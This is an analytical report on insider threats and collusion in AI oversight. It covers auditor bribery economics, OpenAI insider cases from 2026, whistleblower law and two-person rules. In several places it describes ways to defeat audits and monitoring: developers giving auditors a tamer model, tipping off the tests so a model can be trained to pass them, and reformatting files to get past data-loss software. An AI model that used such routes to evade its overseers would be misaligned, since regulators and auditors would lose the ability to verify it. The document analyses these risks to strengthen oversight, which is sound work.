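# Insider threats and collusion in proposals for overseeing AI

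## Whom AI oversight proposals trust, and how that trust can fail

An insider threat is the danger that someone with legitimate access to an organisation will use that access to harm it. Collusion is a secret agreement between people whose job is to check one another. Both are old problems in espionage, policing and accounting. They also matter for governing advanced AI, because most plans for doing so depend at some point on one person recording what they saw and another believing it.

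Such plans multiplied in 2026. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry proposals. CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that a top OpenAI executive has endorsed a plan to require AI companies to undergo third-party safety reviews. In September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI) signed a White House accord, which Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls.

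The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company has now agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety and to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the end of January, each should have minimum internal standards in place and should aim to convene an independent committee of its board to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

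### One chain, three links

Suppose a developer, meaning a company that trains advanced AI models, finishes a new one. Its staff test whether the model can help a novice break into a corporate network, and they record the result. An outside auditor checks the record and perhaps reruns some of the tests. A regulator reads the auditor's report and decides whether the developer can release the model. The auditor and the regulator are both overseers, as is anyone else whose job is to check a developer or another regulated party, including the developer's own compliance team.

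The developer's staff know the most about the model, and everyone later in the oversight process depends on them. A corrupt employee could steal the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and whoever has a copy of the weights has the model. The employee could also alter a test score, conceal a test that went badly, or give the auditor a tamer version of the model than the one customers will use. Only a fairly demanding audit would catch that last deception. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four levels of assurance, and auditors start confirming at the second level that the model they examined is the model in use.

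Auditors are trusted to examine a system closely and report what they find, so the obvious abuse is false approval. An auditor can also warn the developer which tests are coming, which gives staff time to train the model to pass them. Thorough audits need deep access, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such access could lead to leaks, theft or sabotage of commercial secrets or assets that matter to national security. They propose a secure test environment that stops the auditor from carrying material out and stops the company from watching or influencing the tests.

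Regulators rarely have the staff to redo an auditor's work. A corrupt official could approve a release that the evidence does not support, hold back an adverse report, or tell a company when inspectors will arrive. Such a warning takes almost no effort and leaves little trace. Under the White House accord, this final check is weak even without corruption, because the company hires its auditor and a committee of its own board reviews compliance.

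One corrupt tester can be enough to produce a falsely clean report. If the tester deletes a bad result, the auditor may approve the record and the regulator may rely on that approval, both in good faith.

### Insiders and collusion

In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as any person who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. This includes contractors, vendors and repair staff, and would also include an auditor with a badge and a login. CISA also counts carelessness and accidents, such as losing a storage drive or mistyping an email address, as insider threats.

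An insider here is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information; the term does not imply wrongdoing. A compromised insider is one who breaks the organisation's rules because of money, ideology, grievance, coercion or recruitment by an outside party. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, instead use "insider" on its own to mean a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Researchers including Martin and Mercer now also call AI models with privileged access insiders, as do Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, but the subject here is people.

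Martin and Mercer make two observations about human insiders that matter for AI developers. First, most known insiders turned after they joined, and deliberate infiltration is less common, which limits what a background check at hiring can do. Second, the insiders who could do the most harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outside power, such as a hostile state. They also admit that much of personnel security rests on custom, with limited evidence behind it, so the familiar remedies deserve some doubt.

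In this report, collusion means that the checker and the checked have come to an arrangement. The word has a wider meaning in economics. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes it as a coordinated departure from the rules by several parties to gain an advantage at others' expense, which would include a price-fixing cartel. CISA uses "collusive threat" for an insider working with an outside party such as a criminal gang. This report calls that person a compromised insider.

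Idowu and colleagues list conditions that make collusion easier: a small group whose members deal with each other repeatedly, high stakes with clear mutual gains, barriers that keep newcomers out, and weak outside monitoring. AI auditing seems close to meeting these conditions. A few companies train the most capable models, and Brundage and colleagues note that the pool of technical experts is small. They reasonably want auditors to be accredited to ensure quality, but accreditation is also a barrier to entry.

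### Four kinds of failure

Most security measures are designed to stop a lone insider, such as an engineer who copies the weights or edits a log without the knowledge of colleagues, who would object. A two-person rule requires two authorised people for a sensitive action, so the engineer has to find help. Separation of duties has much the same effect, because it prevents one person from both carrying out a task and approving or concealing it.

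A safeguard that requires two people fails if they collude. Colluding is harder than acting alone, because the first person has to approach the second, who may report it. How much harder depends on who the two people are. Two strangers in different departments are a better safeguard than two friends with the same grievance.

When a developer and its overseer collude, the company's internal controls are of little use because the people who run them work for the developer. Someone outside the collusion has to detect it. This might be a second auditor, a regulator who investigates independently, or a whistleblower, meaning an insider who discloses wrongdoing to someone able to act on it.

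The last kind of failure comes from an organisation's own leaders. A chief executive might tell the safety team to leave a result out of the record. This requires no bribery, and a two-person rule may not help, because both people answer to the executive. This is common-cause compromise, in which one event corrupts several supposedly independent people at once. To use invented numbers, suppose each of two employees has a 1% chance of being corrupt, independently of the other. The chance that both are corrupt is one in 10,000. Now suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that their shared boss gives such an order, and that both would obey it. The organisation chart is the same, but the chance that both fail is now at least one in 100.

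### Tirole's model of a bought supervisor

The economist Jean Tirole gave the standard account of collusion between a supervisor and the party it supervises in a 1986 paper (an earlier version is Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*). In his account, a principal wants something done and an agent does it. The principal cannot watch the agent directly, so a supervisor watches and reports back. One of Tirole's examples is an auditor who examines a firm for its prospective buyer. In AI oversight, the regulator is the principal, the auditor is the supervisor and the developer is the agent.

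Tirole illustrates the argument with a factory. A worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the owner cannot tell which. So the owner hires an engineer to examine a sample and report the number of faults. If the owner can see every payment between the worker and the engineer, the owner can simply pay the engineer a flat wage, which leaves the engineer no reason to lie, and set the worker's pay according to the report.

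Every reported fault costs the worker money, so if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the two do best when the engineer under-reports faults and they share the money saved. In Tirole's extreme case, where the owner sees only that the parts arrived, the engineer's reports become worthless and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer. Tirole adds that if the owner can observe something else that tracks quality, the owner can tie the engineer's pay to it and recover some of the value of supervision.

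Tirole calls the secret rewards "hidden transfers" and expects most of them to be non-monetary. Long relationships make them easier to sustain, which Tirole thinks helps explain why organisations use consultants and governments move civil servants around. The paper's direct evidence is modest and includes the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of two French public bodies, where foremen mostly sided with the workers they supervised.

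An AI developer usually chooses and pays its own auditor, whereas in Tirole's factory the owner pays the engineer. This makes collusion a greater risk, because the developer can include a reward for a favorable report in the auditor's ordinary fee.

Some collusion produces no false statement. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) distinguish an agreement to misreport a finding from a payment made in advance to stop looking. An auditor who accepts such a payment can skip the hardest test and still truthfully report that the tests they ran found nothing.

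### When a bribe suits both sides

Simple algebra shows when a developer and an auditor could make such a deal. Suppose the developer gains G from a false clean report. With probability q, someone discovers the deal, and the developer loses P and the auditor loses L. An auditor who honestly reports a problem earns R.

The developer will pay any bribe smaller than G − qP, its gain minus its expected loss from discovery. The auditor will want more than qL + R, the expected loss from discovery plus the reward given up. Some bribe can therefore satisfy both whenever

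G − qP > qL + R.

Rearranging gives G − R > q(P + L). The left side is the pair's combined gain from the deal, and the right side is their combined expected punishment.

*Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) derives the same condition for police officers and building inspectors. The one difference in its setting is that the authorities also cancel any bribe they discover, which slightly shifts the range of acceptable bribes but doesn't change whether any bribe is acceptable.

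Here is an invented example. Let G be $50 million, P $200 million, L $100 million and R zero.

| Chance of discovery (q) | The auditor wants more than | The developer will pay less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1m | $48m |
| 5% | $5m | $40m |
| 10% | $10m | $30m |
| 15% | $15m | $20m |
| 17% | $17m | $16m |

At a 5% chance of discovery, any bribe between $5 million and $40 million leaves both sides better off. The range narrows as that chance rises and disappears at about 17%. Above that, no bribe benefits both sides, however well they get on.

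Heavier penalties are a weak substitute for detection in this example. With q at 5%, the combined penalties would have to rise from $300 million to $1 billion to make the deal unprofitable. An auditing firm cannot lose more than it has, which is why Polinsky and Shavell cap fines at the offender's wealth. Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, studied a factory and a corruptible pollution inspector, and found that a higher penalty for corruption may increase pollution. The hope of bribes gives an inspector a motive to look for violations, and a higher penalty can weaken that motive.

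At q = 5%, the reward for an honest adverse finding would have to be $35 million to remove the auditor's temptation to take a bribe. By comparison, Brundage and colleagues guess, with much uncertainty, that a basic audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the most thorough kinds several million dollars a year. Large rewards also encourage false accusations, which is Polinsky and Shavell's main warning about them. Suppose an invented finding has a one-in-ten chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the auditor the reward and a further $100 million. Inventing findings would then be profitable at any reward above about $11 million, far less than the $35 million needed to stop bribery.

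The "bribe" can be next year's contract or a well-paid job at the developer. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on an audit's result, but that this rule is not enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on pleasing the client. In the algebra, that belief makes R negative. If an honest adverse finding would cost the auditor $5 million in lost business, then at q = 5% the smallest bribe the auditor would accept falls from $5 million to zero. The auditor will soften the report without any offer from the developer, so investigators will have no payment to find.

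The condition shows when a corrupt deal would be profitable, but not how often people make one. Polinsky and Shavell assume for simplicity that every mutually profitable bribe happens, though they note that one might not, because the bribed party may later demand more or because each side may misjudge what the other would accept. The model also omits honesty, and plenty of auditors would refuse any bribe.

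Bribery also weakens deterrence for everyone considering an offence. In Polinsky and Shavell's numerical example, an offender faces an 11% chance of a $10,000 fine, an expected cost of $1,100. Once enforcers take bribes and extort money from innocent people, the extra expected cost of breaking the rules falls to $539.

The most important number is therefore q, which depends on people detecting bribery. Polinsky and Shavell assume that these people cannot themselves take bribes. That is reasonable in a model, but in the AI chain it leaves open whether the regulator, the second auditor or the employee who might speak up can be bribed.

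### Do the proposals neglect all this?

The evidence so far is mixed on whether people who design AI oversight have ignored insider threats and collusion. Some advocacy takes the auditor's honesty for granted. For example, the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* promises that AI auditors will act like financial accounting firms, and treats that as enough reason to trust them.

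Brundage and colleagues are far more explicit, stating what an audit cannot detect at each of their four levels. At the first level, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value and would miss any intentional concealment. At the second, they gather their own evidence over several months but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. At the third, they have full access for years and should catch most concealment, but they could miss collusion among several parties and have to assume that at least one auditor is honest and competent. The fourth level, which Brundage and colleagues judge infeasible today, is meant to withstand determined cheating by using several audit teams that share no dependencies, unannounced inspections and bounties for whistleblowers.

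They also want to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client, require waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms, and bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the companies they audit. At the third level, someone other than the company has to pay the auditor. They called for progress on alternative ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, which is also the deadline for the six companies in the White House accord to hire their auditors.

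People have thought about corrupt overseers, so the broad claim of neglect is wrong. A narrower version is harder to dismiss. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as the starting point for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At both levels, the auditor assumes that the company is not lying.

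## Two cases at OpenAI in October 2026: a hidden recorder and three departures

Two insider cases at OpenAI became public in the first half of October 2026. Federal agents arrested an engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. Days earlier, news broke that the company had parted with three employees who allegedly gave confidential details to an outside group that tests AI models. No court has ruled on the merits of either case. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and the three former employees deny wrongdoing.

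A corporate security team would treat both cases as insider threats, but they have opposite implications for AI oversight. Engineers should not bug meetings, yet an overseer may learn the most important facts about a model from an employee who decides to talk.

### The recorder behind the television

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. According to the criminal complaint, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recording device on 30 September 2026 in a San Francisco conference room that executives use. Someone had plugged it into the back of the room's television, hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September.

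Security cameras allegedly recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates before the discovery, although he was not authorized to enter it or join meetings there. On 5 October, the complaint says, he went into the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day he allegedly left a bag unattended in another room, and security staff who opened it found his wallet, his ID and a second recorder much like the one behind the television. Some later coverage, including KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026), says the 5 October footage shows him planting the device, which is inconsistent with staff having found it five days earlier.

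Agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him that day. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes the charge as using "or endeavoring to use" a device to intercept oral communications. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it carries up to five years in prison. This eavesdropping charge is much narrower than espionage or the theft of trade secrets, but officials have presented the case as a matter of national security, and the Justice Department's counterintelligence section assisted with it. Constantin noted in mid-October that prosecutors had not alleged that any foreign government directed Alfozan, and had offered no motive. OpenAI says it lost no model weights, source code or customer data.

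Much of the evidence about preparation comes from questions that Alfozan allegedly typed into software. Before 28 September, according to the Justice Department, he used a productivity tool to ask repeatedly about OpenAI's building addresses, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a court filing alleging that he also used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's staff to search for internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia, and to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. Prosecutors also say he used his wife's account with an AI chatbot to work out how to build the recorder. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* lists topics including continuous recording, recording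 triggered by speech, live listening and encrypting the memory card.

An internal tool that can answer questions from all of a company's documents saves an insider a lot of work. Without one, someone curious about the executives' travel would have to open many files or ask colleagues, who might wonder why. The tool can also record every question, and that record is far better evidence than a colleague's memory of a conversation. But the record can help prevent an incident only if somebody reads it in time.

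The Saudi connection is the least clear part of the case. Prosecutors say that Alfozan exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family about AI projects in the kingdom, and was in touch with the Saudi communications ministry, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). In May 2026 the royal allegedly told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did, and Alfozan replied "100". Reuters reports that the royal was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. This is compatible with recruitment as a spy, but also with a government's ordinary effort to hire back a skilled citizen.

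### What has happened in court

On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail as a flight risk. Prosecutors said he had planned to fly to Riyadh with his wife and son on 12 October on a one-way ticket. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports their allegation that a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets his family then used to leave without him. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover his bail, whatever the amount, which Tse said seemed "like a blank check".

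Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage. On 24 November Tse changed course and granted release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, adding that the government did not have one. The bail ruling did not decide the eavesdropping charge.

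The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors say that they found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens recorded at OpenAI throughout September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes them as saying that many of those involve "discussions of what may be trade secrets". At least one recording allegedly includes representatives of a foreign government, and prosecutors say that Alfozan had AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content. Both sides could be right, since prosecutors could have found the recordings without finding evidence of whom they were for.

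OpenAI thinks the device behind the television had been there for about two days. If prosecutors are right that recordings were made throughout September, those recordings would have to come from earlier visits or other devices, which OpenAI's security staff would have missed for weeks.

On 25 November, prosecutors asked a judge to revoke the release, and a hearing on that motion was due on 3 December. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

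### What staff had warned about

Some former employees were not surprised by the recorder. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, has written publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

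The most relevant complaint here is that ordinary employees could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo, and the five people said that anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. The monorepo was dense and confusing, which may once have protected it a little, but AI agents can now sift through that much material.

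OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. The company told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor the model weights. It has also restricted access to sensitive research. Two people described a change of strategy. One said that in August a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure.

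The two accounts are fairly close, though the five sources are anonymous and some may have grievances. OpenAI disputes how much the open store contained, and does not seem to dispute that many people had access to it. Tighter code permissions would not have stopped anyone from plugging a recorder into a television, but they would limit what the next insider could find by asking an internal AI tool, provided the tool obeys the same permissions as its user.

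### The Google engineer who copied files for a year

An older case has already reached a verdict. Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 and gave Ding the access to confidential material about its AI supercomputers that the job required. The indictment, described in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, alleges that Ding copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023.

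Ding allegedly pasted data from Google's source files into the Apple Notes application on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them. This got past Google's data loss prevention system, software that looks for confidential material leaving a network. Meanwhile, a young Chinese technology company had offered Ding the post of chief technology officer, and Ding spent about five months in China, where investors were told that Ding held that post. By May 2023 Ding had also founded a company.

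Google found the uploads in late December 2023, around 19 months after they began. It looked for them only after learning that Ding had pitched that company at an investor conference in Beijing. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The original indictment had four counts, all of theft, and prosecutors added the rest later.

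The two cases test different defences. Alfozan allegedly went where he had no permission to go, which locks and cameras can in principle catch. Ding had permission to read the files, so the only defence was at the point where they left the network, and changing the file format was enough to get past it. In each case the company found out from something visible outside its software, a gadget behind a television in Alfozan's case and a public pitch in Beijing in Ding's.

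Ding's indictment also alleges that in December 2023 another Google employee used Ding's badge to scan into a US building while Ding was in China, so that Ding appeared to be at work. The colleague may have thought of it as a favour. The entry log was supposed to be an independent check on where Ding was, but one colleague's help was enough to defeat it.

### Three departures

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had parted ways with three people. Two were safety researchers and one was a research programme manager, according to Bloomberg's reporting as summarised in *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the three had allegedly given company details to an outside group that tests AI models, including some about how OpenAI's systems are built.

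OpenAI said that its investigation "confirmed that these individuals mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It did not name the staff or the group. The group's account is therefore missing, including whether it asked for the information, whether it had a contract with OpenAI and what it did with what it received.

The three fired researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, published an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council on 8 October, denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that they wrote that communications about the firing had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak" and to work in ways that had been an integral part of the job until the week before. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute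 over AI risks* (2026) reports that they also accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. OpenAI replied the next day that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

Whether the firings were fair seems to depend on what kind of disclosure was normal. Safety researchers at AI companies regularly work with outside testers, and it is hard to do that without saying something about how the system works. If managers knew about such exchanges and tolerated them, firing people for one changes the rules after the fact. If the three passed on architectural details they knew were restricted, OpenAI has an ordinary case for dismissal, whatever their motives. The public facts don't settle this, because neither the information nor the recipient is known.

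Constantin calls the timing awkward, since OpenAI had just said it would let outside groups test its models sooner. It is awkward, but the two positions are consistent. A company can want outside testing and also want to decide what the testers see. The second wish is the problem for oversight, because a developer with something to hide would also want that control.

### Why monitoring catches whistleblowers

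Many whistleblowers would count as compromised insiders, as would a researcher who believes a model is dangerous, is angry that managers ignored the warning, and breaks company rules by sending test results to someone outside.

Software that monitors for insider threats can detect that someone opened files unrelated to their current project, made copies, or sent material to an address outside the company, but it cannot determine why. Someone documenting a concealed test failure might do all of these things because they, like a thief, need the documents.

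Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, of whom two are stealing files and ten are gathering documents for a safety complaint. A monitoring system flags nine in ten people in each group and one in a hundred of everyone else. It will flag about two thieves, nine complainants and 50 people who were doing nothing unusual. Making the system more sensitive would not help it tell thieves from complainants, since their network activity looks alike.

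A human investigator employed by the developer then has to look into each alert. Even an honest investigator will learn who is preparing a complaint, perhaps before that person has contacted anyone. If the complaint is about senior managers and the investigator reports to them, the managers can learn of it too. They can then remove the employee's access, or find a genuine breach of the rules about documents and fire the employee for that. A court would find it difficult to tell whether the breach or the complaint was the real reason.

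None of this makes monitoring a mistake. Ding copied files for almost a year, and better monitoring would have been very welcome. OpenAI can also reasonably argue that access controls mean little if each employee can decide alone which outsiders to exempt. A small testing group may have much weaker security than the developer, so a spy might prefer to steal the information from it. Asked about security, Widmann told Reuters that OpenAI's recent actions "show that programme doing its job". She did not specify which actions, and employees could easily think she meant the firings as well as the arrest, which may affect whether they speak up.

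One way to reduce the conflict is to agree in advance on a few places where employees can safely take concerns. Investigators could then leave those communications alone and treat the rest like any other leak. Whistleblower law is meant to work in roughly this way.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026 and is the main American whistleblower law written specifically for AI staff. It covers companies that train the largest models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It imposes safety duties on developers but has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York depend on the state's general labour law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would create a federal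 protection.

| Law | Who has protection | What the disclosure must concern | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, or a colleague in a similar role with power to investigate or fix the problem |
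| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | A suspected breach of any law or regulation | Government and law enforcement bodies, superiors, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A suspected breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies |
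| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, a failure to respond to a serious danger from AI, or a security lapse that could let a foreign entity acquire the technology | Federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress, or superiors |

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is roughly one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. For most complaints, reporting a breach of the Act is easier than reporting a catastrophic risk. Large developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee can report the company for breaking its own published rules without having to predict a catastrophe.

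The Act also shifts the burden of proof. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This helps employees whose managers search for a breach of document rules, though they still have to sue and may spend years out of work. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for disclosures, give monthly updates to the person who used it, and report disclosures to officers and directors every quarter. Such a channel may not be very anonymous when the company also logs who opened the relevant files.

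The federal bill would cover OpenAI staff's security warnings better than SB 53 does. It would clearly cover an employee who reported that a foreign government could easily obtain the company's technology. Under SB 53, the same employee would have to connect the lapse to a catastrophic danger or to a violation of SB 53 itself, such as a failure to follow the company's published practices for securing model weights.

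Trade-secret law, under which the jury convicted Ding, also gives immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A worried employee can therefore take documents to a lawyer before deciding what to do. However, the immunity covers only trade-secret claims and does not by itself stop the employer from firing the employee.

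### Whether telling an outside evaluator would count

On these texts, giving information to a private evaluator would not qualify, because an evaluator is not a public authority, the employee's superior or a colleague. Under SB 53, this would be true even if the employee were right about the danger and the evaluator were highly competent. If the allegations against the three OpenAI employees are accurate, the Act's list of recipients would probably not cover what they did, whether or not the details concerned a catastrophic risk. They might have other claims, for instance if they had also raised concerns inside the company and could show that OpenAI fired them for that. OpenAI denies firing them for raising concerns.

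Sharing with an evaluator can still be lawful when the developer has authorised it, and it is then ordinary work that needs no whistleblower protection. Problems arise when the developer has not authorised it, or has authorised only some of it and the boundary is unclear.

There is a good argument for keeping the list of recipients short. A thief gains nothing by sending secrets to the attorney general, so an employer can safely exempt messages to that office from monitoring. If any organisation that called itself an AI evaluator could receive protected disclosures, a hostile state could set one up. Even a genuine evaluator may employ someone a rival has bribed.

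But the short list is a problem for plans that rely on outside auditors. Suppose an employee learns that the developer has given its auditor a tamer version of the model than the one customers will use. The auditor most needs to know this, and could confirm it within days by testing the released model, but SB 53 does not protect an employee who warns the auditor directly. It protects one who tells the attorney general, whose office may have nobody able to interpret the evidence, or a manager, who may have arranged the swap.

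Legislators could close this gap by adding accredited auditors to the list, for facts relevant to an audit they are carrying out. A developer could do much the same by promising in a contract not to punish staff who speak privately to its auditor about the audit. Both measures would give more people access to a developer's secrets. They would also do little good if the auditor depends on the developer for income, because the auditor would then have a reason to tell the developer which employee had spoken.

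## The two-person rule in nuclear weapons and at the National Security Agency

Linwei Ding needed nobody's approval to copy Google's files. The traditional safeguard against a lone insider like him is the two-person rule. The US military has applied it to nuclear weapons for decades and has worked out the details more thoroughly than most organisations have. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, announced its own version in 2013, after a contractor copied a large number of its secrets. The NSA found the rule much harder to put into practice than the military had.

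### Never alone with the weapon

The two-person rule is the most important part of procedural security for nuclear weapons, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a US Department of Defense handbook. At least two people must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon. Each must have passed screening that includes a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a check of personnel records and an interview.

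The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) requires each member of the pair to understand the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised act promptly. A cook with a top-secret clearance would not qualify, because the cook could watch a technician sabotage a warhead without recognising it.

The Air Force uses the term "no-lone zone" for an area where nobody may be alone with a weapon or a critical component. A violation occurs when a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper, even if they touched nothing, and anyone who notices must report it. In a team of three or more, one person may temporarily go out of sight in a place where they could do no harm, such as a lavatory.

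Two people who hold only interim certification cannot form a team, and the guard who controls entry to a zone cannot serve as the second person for somebody inside it. "Sigma 14" information covers ways to set off a weapon without authority. The Air Force also excludes anyone with access to this information from any team that could reach a weapon, so that people who know how to misuse one don't have the opportunity.

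Locks help enforce the two-person rule. One approved way to store critical components is to put two padlocks on every entrance and make sure that no individual can open both, so a person who ignores the rule still can't get in alone. The Air Force permits exceptions in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon, but a war exercise does not count as an emergency.

### How a missile launch enforces the rule

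A written rule works only if the second person objects. In the underground centres that control America's land-based nuclear missiles, the Minuteman IIIs, the equipment partly enforces the rule. Each centre has two officers, and a launch requires them to turn keys that are too far apart for one person to turn within the short time allowed, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*.

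The two officers cannot launch on their own initiative, because they need a code from outside. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require both officers to authenticate an order before beginning any launch command. The Air Force also may not let a single person, a team of code couriers or an installation team hold a combination of codes that would reveal the information needed to launch.

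Other crews provide a further check. Normally at least two launch centres in a squadron must monitor every missile and be able to block its launch. If only one centre sends a launch command, a timer of at least 30 minutes runs before the launch, so that the other crews can notice and cancel it. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorised command must start blocking it immediately. If one centre could launch a missile that no other centre could block, personnel must lock the missile's safety switch or insert pins that disable it. Two corrupt officers who had obtained the codes would therefore still need several other crews to do nothing for half an hour.

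In quiet periods one of the two officers may sleep. Both must be awake if the sealed authentication materials are out, if the blast door isn't secured, if the centre is operating without another to back it up, or if there is a visitor. The Air Force makes an exception for visits by a few senior commanders, but only if the commander has never had access to studies of unauthorised launches and doesn't know the current unlock values. These restrictions are sensible because a senior commander is the person two junior officers would find hardest to refuse.

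The two-person rule does not restrain the president, who has sole authority over the use of US nuclear weapons. Launch officers check that an order is authentic but do not decide whether it is wise. If the president gave a reckless order, every crew would receive it with valid codes.

### The NSA after Snowden

Edward Snowden was a contractor working as a system administrator for the NSA in Hawaii. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing classified documents he had taken. Administrators' accounts can often read and copy material that ordinary users cannot, because administrators keep the computers running. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told Congress that the agency had about 1,000 system administrators, most of them contractors (The Washington Times, 2013). Rappler quotes him as admitting that "the system did not work as it should have" and that no red flags had gone up.

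Alexander's main remedy was a "two-man rule". According to Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions*, two people with comparable authority and experience would have to be present before anyone could reach highly sensitive data, even for routine maintenance. Requiring comparable authority is sensible, since a trainee may not dare to question a senior colleague. Some intelligence agencies already had such a rule, according to a news report quoted in Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013). Techdirt complained that the NSA was making whistleblowing harder instead of collecting less data. That description is fair, because a second administrator obstructs a whistleblower as much as a spy.

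Alexander later said that the rule was in place but would take time to spread, because the NSA had some 15,000 sites to fix. Schneier, a security expert, quotes him in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* as saying that server rooms were now locked and only teams of two could enter. Schneier also cites the older precedent of John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer who sold encryption secrets.

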